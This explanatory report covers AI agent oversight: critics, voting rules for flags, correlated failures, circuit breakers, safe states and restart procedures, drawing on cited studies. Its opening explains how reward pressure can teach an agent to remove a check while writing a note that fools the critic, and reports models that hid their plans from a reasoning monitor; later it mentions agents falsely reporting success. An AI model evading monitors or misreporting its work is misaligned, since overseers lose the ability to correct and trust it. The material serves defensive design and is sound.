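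Suppose that removing the duplicate check earns the agent 10 points for speed, and that a flag deducts 15. If the critic flags the removal 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 12 points, so the agent loses 2 points on average and training discourages the removal. If the agent sometimes adds its note about the upstream program, and the critic flags that version only 20% of the time, the expected penalty drops to 3 points and the agent gains 7. Any wording that brings the flag rate below two-thirds gives the removal a positive expected score. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the agent learns to remove the check and write the note. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent has no plan to deceive.

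Researchers observed this effect when they penalised models for what a monitor found in their reasoning. At first the misbehaviour became rarer. With further training, some models kept misbehaving but stopped writing down their plans, so the monitor raised fewer flags and the models appeared to be improving.

One precaution is to hide the model's reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Training then does not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent, so a critic that reads the reasoning later is more likely to get an accurate record. The precaution does not protect a critic that reads only actions and final messages if graders reward or penalise the agent for those.

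Developers who want to train an agent on flags can use one critic for training and keep another whose flags never affect the agent. If the first critic's flags become rarer and the second's do not, the agent has probably learned to evade the first critic. The second critic's flags should not influence the agent indirectly either. A team that trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one the second critic flagged least has selected for avoiding those flags, even though it never used them in training.

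### What published work reveals about independent checkers

It is hard to tell from public documents how many agent systems take such precautions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest other material such as technical documentation and engineering notes. One researcher checked each document for descriptions of various safeguards, including an independent validator, meaning a checker that is separate from the component that acts or that uses meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model a second time did not automatically count.

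| Independent validator | Documents |
|---|---|
| Clearly present | 4 |
| Partly described | 36 |
| Unclear | 20 |
| Absent | 2 |
| Not applicable | 1 |

By comparison, 40 documents clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described how the system recorded its actions. Many of the 36 partial cases mentioned a critic, judge or reviewer without explaining what separated it from the agent.

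Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and they report no check of the coding by a second person. The count also includes only independent checkers described in the documents. A company may have one it has never disclosed, so the four cases do not mean that 6% of agent systems have an independent checker. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that developers publish four facts about any validator: who or what it is, what evidence it receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when a check fails.

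### Whether a critic can be another language model

Some people conclude from the studies of shared errors that no language model should supervise another. Charles Yeomans, chief executive of Atombeam, takes this view in an RTInsights opinion piece, *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn’t. Should It?* (2026). He writes that a supervisor "cannot be another LLM" because two models trained on largely the same internet will make correlated mistakes, so their agreement raises confidence without raising accuracy. He compares this with aviation, where primary and backup hydraulics must not share a failure mode. He proposes instead a system with its own record of established facts and the authority to withhold an answer, but he offers no test of such a system.

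Yeomans is right that agreement between models is weak evidence, but this pattern does not rely on agreement, because a critic's silence does not approve anything. A critic is useful if it catches some faults that the agent and the other critics miss, which is still possible with an error correlation of 0.56.

Avoiding language models does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of automated judge from two suppliers and found that its errors correlated with those of language models. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the people who set the correct answers. Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the kind of model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that verifies an argument step by step with two judges that assess it as a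 whole. At least one of the three erred on 15 problems, and all three erred on only two of those, though the sample is small.

Ordinary code is the clearest alternative, since a fixed rule shares no training with the agent and no explanation can persuade it. But code can check only what someone thought to specify. It can compare two bank account numbers, for example, but not determine what a manager meant by "the customer figures". Shi and DiFranzo also point out that a deterministic test can be fully independent of the model and still be irrelevant to whether anyone had the authority to act.

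The two kinds of critic can make up for each other's weaknesses. A test that compares the bills the old and new invoicing programs produce from last month's data would catch the double charges, whatever the agent's note claims. But a company that never expected anyone to change the duplicate check would probably not have written that test. A language model that reads the change may notice that it could affect what customers pay, and can suggest in its flag the comparison that would show whether it does.

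## Combining several critics: misses and false trips

How much a second or third critic adds depends on the rule for turning their flags into a stop. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's shared drive, and for every file it tries to delete, three critics each check whether the user asked for the deletion. Each critic misses 20% of the harmful deletions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

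### One flag or two

If any one flag trips the breaker, a harmful deletion goes through only when every critic misses it, and a harmless one goes through only when no critic flags it. Writing $m_i$ for the miss rate of critic $i$ and $f_i$ for its false-flag rate, the rates for $n$ critics together are

$$\text{miss} = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n, \qquad \text{false trip} = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

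The three critics together miss $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of harmful deletions. They stop $1 - 0.99^3$, or 3.0%, of harmless ones. That is one twenty-fifth of a single critic's misses and three times its false trips.

The company could require two flags out of three instead. A harmful deletion then goes through if two or three critics miss it, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3$, or 10.4%. The same sum with 1% in place of 20% gives a false-trip rate of 0.03%. For $n$ equal critics and a rule that requires $k$ flags, the general formulas are

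$$\text{miss} = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i} m^i (1-m)^{n-i}, \qquad \text{false trip} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} f^i (1-f)^{n-i}$$

The table shows the average results for 100,000 deletions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-trip rate | Harmful deletions stopped | Harmless deletions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 20% | 1% | 80 | 999 |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 3.0% | 99 | 2,967 |
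| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.03% | 90 | 30 |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% | 51 | Fewer than 1 |

When a flag from any one of the three critics is enough to stop an action, only about 3% of the stops are justified. Requiring two flags raises that to 75%, but ten harmful deletions get through instead of one.

Voting works only if the critics all check for the same thing. The three payment critics described earlier each checked something different, and only the account critic compared bank details. A two-of-three rule would have let the £4,800 payment go to the new account, because the other two critics had no reason to flag it.

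### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems call these rules one-out-of-three (1oo3) and two-out-of-three (2oo3). Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline that should shut down when its pressure reaches 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure, and the system trips when two of them report the limit, which makes the sensors 2oo3. The system then closes two valves, and because either can stop the flow alone, the valves are one-out-of-two (1oo2).

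In a system that needs $M$ signals out of $N$ to trip, $M$ false signals are enough to cause a false trip, and $N - M + 1$ failed sensors are enough to prevent a real one. A one-out-of-three system therefore withstands two failed sensors but no false signals, while a two-out-of-three system withstands one of either. PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, gives this balance as the reason for using two-out-of-three, saying that one-out-of-three makes a plant much safer but does little about false trips.

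According to *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a two-out-of-three system becomes a one-out-of-two system if one unit is stuck in the tripped position. If one unit can no longer trip, the system becomes two-out-of-two, and both remaining units must respond. If one of the three critics flags everything, the other two have a combined miss rate of 4% and a false-trip rate of 2.0%. If one never flags, those rates are 36% and 0.01%. A critic that never flags is more dangerous and harder to notice, since it still returns a receipt for every action.

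IEC 61511, the industry's standard for these systems, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips as well as a level of protection. Ye writes that engineers often neglect false trips, even though frequent ones can lead operators to bypass the system and every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error.

### When critics share a weakness

Reliability engineers have long known that backup components can fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling this to the nuclear industry's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The widely used beta-factor model assumes that a share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent.

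For three critics with a miss rate of $m$, the joint miss rate under the any-flag rule becomes approximately

$$\beta m + \big((1-\beta)\,m\big)^3$$

If the three critics share a quarter of their misses, each critic's 20% miss rate splits into 5% shared and 15% independent. The joint miss rate is then $0.05 + 0.15^3$, or about 5.3%, nearly seven times the 0.8% expected if all misses were independent. Almost all of it comes from the shared part, which more critics of the same kind cannot reduce. Two critics would miss about 7.3%, three 5.3% and ten 5.0%.

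Shared false flags have the opposite effect on the any-flag rule. If the critics also share a quarter of their false flags, the false-trip rate falls from 3.0% to 2.5%, because some false flags land on the same deletion. Under two-of-three voting, the rate rises from 0.03% to 0.27%. The safety-engineering company exida describes the same pattern in industrial systems, where shared failures damage whichever property the designer added the extra component to improve.

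Engineers have tended to underestimate $\beta$. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and proposed values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. An earlier handbook had given 5% to 7%. The number of shared failures varied a great deal between installations, so an average can be wrong for a particular installation.

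The review also separates the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. If the same technician miscalibrates every level gauge on a tank, the wrong calibration is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor. On the shared drive, a folder of current contracts might be misleadingly named "old_backup". That causes a shared miss only if all three critics read the name and none opens the folder. Giving one critic access to the contents removes the coupling, even if nobody fixes the name.

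For language models, a quarter may be too low. In the example above, the critics' misses have a correlation of about 0.2. Studies described earlier found average error correlations of 0.39 among nine judges and 0.56 among three frontier models. If the three critics' misses were that closely correlated, their joint miss rate under the beta-factor model would be about 9% or 12%. These estimates are rough because the studies covered other tasks and counted every kind of error.

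Kohli converts the correlation $\rho$ into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For the nine judges this gives 2.18 votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight judges amounted to 3.51 votes, even when all ten agreed. These figures describe the weight of a vote, so they can understate what an extra critic adds under the any-flag rule.

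### From one action to a whole session

Over a whole session, every action is another opportunity for a false flag. With a false-flag rate of $f$ and $N$ independent checks, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

At a false-flag rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic reported for its full check, a session with 200 checks has a 55% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, because a critic that misunderstands one command will probably misunderstand the next similar one. With clustering, fewer sessions would have a false flag, but those that did would have several.

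For the three critics on the shared drive, the any-flag rule gives about six false trips in 200 harmless deletions, and a session with no false trips would be very rare. With two-of-three voting, the chance of even one false trip is 6%. Misses also accumulate. If the agent attempts five separate harmful deletions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 4% under the any-flag rule and 42% under two-of-three voting, assuming independence.

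A company can instead start from the share of falsely interrupted sessions it will accept. Keeping the chance of a false flag below 10% over 200 checks requires a false-flag rate of about 0.05% per check, an eighth of Anthropic's figure. *E-valuator* (2025) controls the false-flag rate for the whole session with a sequential hypothesis test. The test accumulates evidence after each step, and its threshold limits the chance that a successful session will ever be flagged.

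A strict limit on false alarms can prevent a detector from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns, while an agent is still working, that the task is likely to fail. When false alarms were limited to 10% of successful sessions, the system raised no alarms in 25 of 48 test runs. In those runs, so many successful sessions had reached the highest risk level that alarms at that level alone would have exceeded the limit. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, one configuration caught 83.7% of failing sessions, with false alarms in 8.8% of successful ones. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, no configuration caught more than 31.3% of failing sessions. These results are for failed tasks, which may be easier or harder to recognise than harmful actions.

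Counting flags is another way to suppress isolated errors. If a breaker trips only after three flags in a row, and each check has an independent 0.4% chance of raising a false flag, the chance that three given checks all do so is about one in 16 million.

The price is a late reaction. Suppose the agent makes one harmful deletion after another and a critic catches each with probability $p$. The average number of deletions before $k$ flags in a row is

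$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, it takes an average of 4.8 attempted harmful deletions to trip the breaker, because every miss restarts the count. If each flag also holds its own deletion, about one harmful deletion gets through before the breaker trips. If flags only add to the count, nearly four get through. A harmless action between harmful deletions also restarts the count.

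Counting flags also prevents false trips less reliably than the one-in-16-million figure suggests. An agent that retries a harmless command three times may get the same mistaken flag each time. Three flags in a row are therefore good evidence that the agent keeps trying something the critic flags, but weak evidence that the flags are correct.

### Letting one critic clear another's flag

Claude Code's two-stage check illustrates the tradeoff in letting a second evaluator overrule the first. The first stage can be seen as a critic that flags anything doubtful, and the second as one that can clear those flags. The check stops an action only if both stages object, which engineers would call two-out-of-two.

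Let $c_h$ be the share of correct flags that the second stage clears, and $c_b$ the share of false ones. Then

$$\text{miss} = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,c_h, \qquad \text{false trip} = f_1(1-c_b)$$

Anthropic's published error rates for each stage, given earlier, imply that the second stage cleared about 95% of the false flags. It also cleared about 11% of the correct flags on real overeager actions and about 4% of those on the synthetic attempts to steal data.

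The second stage can tell most false flags from correct ones. But harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that the number of false stops avoided per additional missed dangerous action matters more than the percentages. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, clearing flags avoids about 780 false stops for each additional dangerous action it lets through. If a person needs a minute to deal with each false stop, that saves 13 hours of work. Clearing flags is worthwhile if the typical missed action takes less than 13 hours to put right, but not if it destroys a production database.

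The 780 is uncertain because the 11% is based on only five or six actions. It also depends on somebody properly reviewing every false stop.

A company could let the second stage clear flags only on actions that are easy to undo. For other actions, the flag would stand and the authoriser would receive the second stage's reasoning as evidence.

### Experiments with several checkers

*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) compared the any-flag rule with majority voting on current models. Liu used a program to generate 300 credit memos and plant known defects in them, such as two different figures for the same income. Each model checked every memo against six requirements, once as a single reviewer and three more times for the votes.

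| Model | Single check: misses / false alarms | Any flag of three | Two flags of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.7% / 16.0% | 14.6% / 35.1% | 41.1% / 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 20.8% / 4.7% | 4.4% / 17.4% | 16.0% / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.5% / 1.3% | 7.1% / 2.9% | 15.7% / 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.3% / 0.0% |

If Haiku's three checks had been independent, the any-flag rule would have cut its misses to about 0.5%. The actual miss rate of 7.1% corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 40%, which is unsurprising when the same model checks three times. The choice of model mattered more than the voting rule. One check by Sonnet 5.5 missed less and raised fewer false alarms than any combination of three checks by Haiku.

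The better rule depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If a share $p$ of the items is defective, the any-flag rule costs less than the majority rule when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{\text{added false-alarm rate}}{\text{reduction in miss rate}} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With defects in 2% of items, Liu found that majority voting was the best rule until a miss was 15 to 55 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that, the any-flag rule was best. For Haiku the threshold was about 15, and it would be about 300 if only one item in 1,000 were defective. The three independent critics on the shared drive happen to have almost the same thresholds. The memos were short, and every defect was an inconsistency that a program could verify, so a critic that has to work out what a user wanted may have quite different error rates.

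Liu also divided the six requirements among three reviewers, two each. On the three weaker models, this team caught more defects than a single reviewer, but it raised more false alarms and never had the lowest cost in the comparison. Some of the false alarms arose because each reviewer saw only its own requirements. For example, the Sonnet reviewer responsible for stated income objected to a sentence about a housing allowance, which came under a requirement it had not seen. Specialised critics should probably be shown each other's requirements, since doing this reduced the team's false alarms from 1.3% to 0.3% on Sonnet and from 2.5% to 1.3% on Haiku.

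Combining different methods can work much better than adding models. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test, in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Six open-weight models judged both the faulty records and the correct originals. Ghafouri measured discrimination, which is how much more often a judge flags the faulty version than the original. The best single model scored 0.81, and all six together scored only about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

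A majority vote of the models detected 87% of the errors, and a rule-based checker detected 71%. Together they detected 97%. If their misses were independent, they would detect about $1 - 0.13 \times 0.29$, or 96%, so they missed the same errors about as often as chance would predict. The checker caught none of the wrong medical codes, while the majority vote caught all of them. Of the laboratory values that the agent misreported, the checker caught 70% and the majority vote caught 35%.

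The experiment provides little evidence about how many false trips the checker would cause. Ghafouri used only originals that the checker had already passed, so its false-alarm rate on them was zero by design. The models' false alarms were a problem even without the checker. If 1% of records contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

Ghafouri also read the explanations behind 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine, the model had identified a contradiction between a reported value and the patient's record but still rated the case safe. A critic required to flag every such contradiction would have caught those nine cases, but it would also flag contradictions that do not matter.

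Adding a critic that uses a different method does not always help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) combined a simple statistical detector with a language-model judge to find agents that had wrongly reported success. Combining them raised the score from 0.834 to 0.855, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector was already much stronger than the judge. When each could send 10% of sessions to a person, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%.

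Two experiments on older models are now mainly of historical interest. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models, none newer than mid-2025, assess feedback on students' programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models judged it invalid raised this to 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The models accepted feedback so readily that even this lower threshold missed most of the invalid feedback.

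Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had six copies of a model vote on each answer and generated a new answer if too few approved. In one task, a GPT-3.5 chatbot had to keep a password secret from a customer. It revealed the password in 22% of its unchecked answers and in 3.2% of those the checkers approved. A formula that treated all bad answers as equally easy to spot had predicted 2.2%. One that allowed some to be more convincing than others predicted 4.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match three.)

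Watts and Sokol extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at 41 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Reaching that rate would require at least one safe answer to get more approval from the checkers than every unsafe one. A thousand test answers cannot establish that this condition holds, and it would fail if a single unsafe answer reliably fooled the checkers.

### Settings for irreversible and reversible actions

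Irreversible actions justify the any-flag rule, because one miss can easily do more harm than several hundred false trips. The critics should use different methods where possible, and none should be able to clear another's flag. For actions that are easy to undo, two-of-three voting or a second check that can clear flags causes far fewer interruptions. Counting rules are useful in both cases because they catch persistent problems, but they should not be the only protection against an action that does its damage the first time.

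Applying the any-flag rule only to actions that can't be undone reduces false trips. Suppose five of the agent's 200 deletions are permanent and the company's backups cover the other 195. If the any-flag rule applies to the five and two-of-three voting to the rest, a harmless session has about a 19% chance of a false trip. Applying the any-flag rule to all 200 would make a false trip almost certain. The critics would still miss only 0.8% of harmful permanent deletions, or 5.3% if they share a quarter of their misses.

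Ordinary code should sort actions by whether they can be undone, using facts such as whether a backup exists, and treat unclear cases as irreversible. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, a harmful deletion is reversible only if someone notices it before then. The looser rule is therefore safest for files that people open every week, while deleting a contract that nobody will need until next year should be treated as irreversible.

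## Stopping the agent and starting it again

The rule for combining flags determines when the agent stops, but a stop can range from a warning to losing access to every account the agent uses. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move 600 appointments from its old calendar to a new one. For each appointment, the agent copies the entry, deletes the original and sends the patient a text confirming the time. After 200 appointments, a critic detects that the copies are an hour late because the two calendars handle summer time differently.

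### Six kinds of stop

The clinic could respond in any of these ways, listed from the weakest to the strongest:

| Response | Effect at the clinic | What it leaves unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agent reads that the times look wrong | The next deletion runs anyway, and the agent may ignore the warning |
| Hold on one action | The next deletion waits | The agent keeps copying entries and texting patients |
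| Hold on everything that depends on the action | Copying, deleting and texting all wait, while the agent drafts the staff rota | The 200 wrong entries remain, and so does any link that nobody recorded |
| Undoing the last step | The harness restores the last deleted entry | The other 199 entries are still wrong, and patients have read their messages |
| Ending the session | The harness runs no more of the agent's requests | Programs the agent started may still be running, and its logins still work |
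| Revoking credentials | The calendars and the texting service reject the agent's logins | The texting service may still send messages it has already accepted, and someone else has to correct the entries |

A warning doesn't trip the breaker, because it leaves the response to the agent's model. Holding the next deletion does trip it, but this works badly here because the wrong messages keep going out.

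Holding everything that depends on a doubtful action requires a way to trace the dependencies. Ordinary code can follow data through files and records, so it can detect that the time in each message comes from a copied entry. But it can't follow a fact that the agent has read and later uses, such as a wrong time that the agent types into an email to a doctor. When the dependencies are unclear, a cautious rule is to hold every action that changes something and let the agent keep reading.

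An undo works only if the harness has saved the earlier state and can restore it. The last step must also have been the mistake, but the clinic's problem began 200 appointments earlier.

Ending the session leaves the agent's credentials (the keys and logins that give it access to other systems) intact. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a malfunction could affect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency published this interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance.

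Several of the NCSC's recommendations make credentials easier to revoke. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that last for the shortest workable time. If the clinic's agent has its own identity, the clinic can cut it off without locking out the receptionist who set it up. Short lifetimes help because some services keep accepting a credential until it expires, even after its owner tries to revoke it. The NCSC also suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the credentials to each request so the agent never holds them. The clinic could then end the agent's access by switching off the proxy.

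### When interrupting an agent makes it worse

Warnings and undos let the agent keep working. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help agents finish their tasks. The researchers trained a small language model as a critic to predict, from an agent's steps, whether its task would fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it would rate a random sample from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time.

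When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the harness intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. An append let the action run but told the agent that it might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. Each task allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions. Vasudev and colleagues tested four versions, using each method with the critic's original probabilities and with probabilities corrected by temperature scaling.

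They tested three agents on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and on 30 GAIA tasks for general assistants. They also used 202 ALFWorld tasks for a simulated household robot. The figures below are average success rates over two or three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No critic | Best of the four versions | Worst of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
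| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On the two larger benchmarks, the best version's effect on success ranged from a gain of 2.8 percentage points to a loss of about 26. The gain is statistically significant but small, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as a sign of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate. They also write that no intervention did harm on ALFWorld, but three of the 12 results there are slightly below the figure without a critic, though by less than the experiment could reliably detect. The GAIA results are rough because they come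 from only 30 tasks, but MiniMax's loss of at least 30 points is too large to be noise.

The losses came from interruptions in the agent's first two steps, on tasks it would otherwise have got right almost at once. In one example, the agent had to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. It had the right answer immediately, but the critic interrupted and the agent began a search, which led to another interruption. The agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

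A better critic would not have helped much. Interrupting the Qwen agent at random on HotPotQA, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at the same setting. A perfect critic, which interrupted only the tasks that would otherwise fail, would have gained an estimated 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and picking the better result, again with perfect judgement, would have gained 7 to 11. Running a task twice suits question answering, but not tasks such as sending text messages, because the agent can't take back the worse set.

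More informative warnings did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote a warning suited to the situation, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it reached without a critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### The condition for a useful intervention

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. Let $r$, the recovery rate, be the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and let $d$, the disruption rate, be the share of successes that it turns into failures. The intervention then changes the success rate by

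$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

The change is positive when $p\,r > d - p\,d$. Moving the terms in $p$ to one side gives $p\,(r+d) > d$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot with 50 of the household-robot tasks, the Qwen agent failed about 89% of the time without a critic. The intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so it should help only when the agent's failure rate is above $0.56/(0.12+0.56)$, or about 82%. At the pilot's failure rate, recoveries should add 10.7 percentage points to the success rate and disruptions should remove 6.2, for a net gain of about 4.5. If the agent had failed only 75% of the time, the same rates would have produced a loss of 5 points.

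The full test showed a smaller gain than the pilot. The estimate of $d$ was bound to be imprecise because only about one task in ten succeeded, which left few successes to disrupt. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and would use the intervention only if $p$ exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. They warn that estimates from one kind of task probably do not apply to another.

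The experiment measured how often agents finished their tasks after a critic steered them, not how much harm a halt prevents. If the clinic holds a batch of wrong messages, the hold has succeeded even if the agent never finishes moving the calendar.

The formula can be adapted to this purpose. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would do harm, $r$ the share of those in which the stop prevents the harm, and $d$ the share of harmless runs that it spoils. If preventing one harm is worth as much as finishing $w$ tasks, the condition becomes

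$$p > \frac{d}{w\,r+d}$$

With the robot's rates and a harm that counts as much as 100 tasks, the threshold drops from 82% to about 4.5%. This only illustrates the effect of $w$, since nobody measured these rates for harmful actions, but it suggests that an intervention too disruptive for everyday mistakes could be worthwhile for rare, serious ones.

The experiment also shows that an agent on the right course may abandon it after a mistaken warning. Counting interruptions would miss this harm from false trips. Holding the action for the authoriser without asking the agent to reconsider would probably disrupt the agent less, although the study did not test this. If the authoriser then permits the action, the harness should run it as originally requested.

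### Safe states

Stopping an agent is harmless only if doing nothing is harmless. Before each take-off, for example, pilots calculate a decision speed called V1, above which they may not have enough runway left to stop. Past that speed, they normally continue the take-off even if an engine fails and deal with the problem in the air.

Agents can pass a similar point. If an agent is stopped halfway through a bank transfer, the money may have left one account without reaching the other. Databases avoid this with transactions, which either complete every step or leave everything as it was. An agent that works across a calendar and a texting service usually has no transaction that covers both, so it needs a compensating action, a step prepared in advance to make up for one that nobody can reverse. For the clinic, this could be a second message with the correct time.

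A state is safe if no harm will follow when the agent does nothing more until a person can respond. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on how long the response takes. If the agent stops on Friday evening with 200 of the clinic's appointments scheduled an hour late, the state is safe over the weekend but not once Monday's patients start to arrive.

The EU's AI Act uses the same idea. Once Article 14 applies, the people overseeing a system that the law classes as high-risk must be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places agents that screen job applicants in this class. For such an agent, a safe state might mean that no rejection email goes out while half the applications remain unread.

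Designers can often create safe states by changing the order of the work. The clinic's agent could copy all 600 appointments, let someone compare the two calendars, and only then delete the originals and text the patients. If the agent stopped before the deletions, the old calendar would still be complete and every patient would still have the correct information.

Some sequences of actions have no safe state in the middle. Critics need to finish checking these before the first step, much as pilots must decide whether to abort a takeoff before reaching V1. If a critic raises a flag midway, the harness can continue to the next safe state and then stop. But if finishing would do more harm than stopping, for example by sending money to a fraudster, the harness should stop immediately and run a prepared recovery.

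People should define these uninterruptible sequences in advance and keep them short. If the agent could declare its own, it could avoid almost any stop by claiming to be in the middle of one. The recovery also needs its own credentials, because otherwise revoking the agent's credentials would prevent it.

### What a reset requires

Before restarting the agent, the authoriser has to confirm that the concern is settled and that the systems are in a safe state to continue from. At the clinic, correcting the conversion between the calendars would settle the concern, but the authoriser would still have to deal with the 200 wrong entries and the messages based on them. Otherwise, those patients would arrive at the wrong time.

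The agent's own account is weak evidence on either point, because it may repeat the mistake that tripped the breaker. The clinic can compare the two calendars and get a list of sent messages from the texting service. The NCSC recommends keeping records from the surrounding systems, such as access logs and network traffic, as well as the agent's transcripts. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to protect these logs and, where possible, make them impossible to alter.

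The evidence needed should increase with the force of the stop:

- After a hold on one action, an answer to the question in the critic's report may be enough. The reset covers only that exact action.
- After the harness has ended a session, the agent should usually start a new one. The old conversation may still contain the mistaken assumption or planted instruction that caused the trip.
- After the clinic has revoked credentials, someone should find out how the agent misused them before issuing new ones, which may need narrower permissions.

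Restarting an agent could follow the US workplace rule for electrical breakers, which calls for a qualified person after a second trip. The person who gave the agent its task could clear an obvious false trip, but a second trip over the same concern would go to someone with more expertise.

A trial can help when its effects are easy to reverse. For example, the agent might copy five more appointments without deleting the originals, and ordinary code could then compare the times. This borrows the half-open state from software breakers, but the authoriser still makes the decision. If nobody responds to a reset request, the action should stay on hold or expire.

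According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. They should also decide who can restart it, and the two groups need not be the same. The clinic could let every receptionist stop the agent, since a mistaken stop in a safe state does little harm, but let only the practice manager restart it.

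### Trading halts and restarting by the clock

Stock exchanges instead restart trading after a fixed time, whether or not the cause of the trouble has passed. In the US, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The index hit the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On three of those days it closed below the level that had caused the halt, but it never reached the 13% threshold.

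China's breaker failed much faster. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had a reason to hurry before the second one closed the market. Economists call this the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt speeds up selling and makes the halt more likely.

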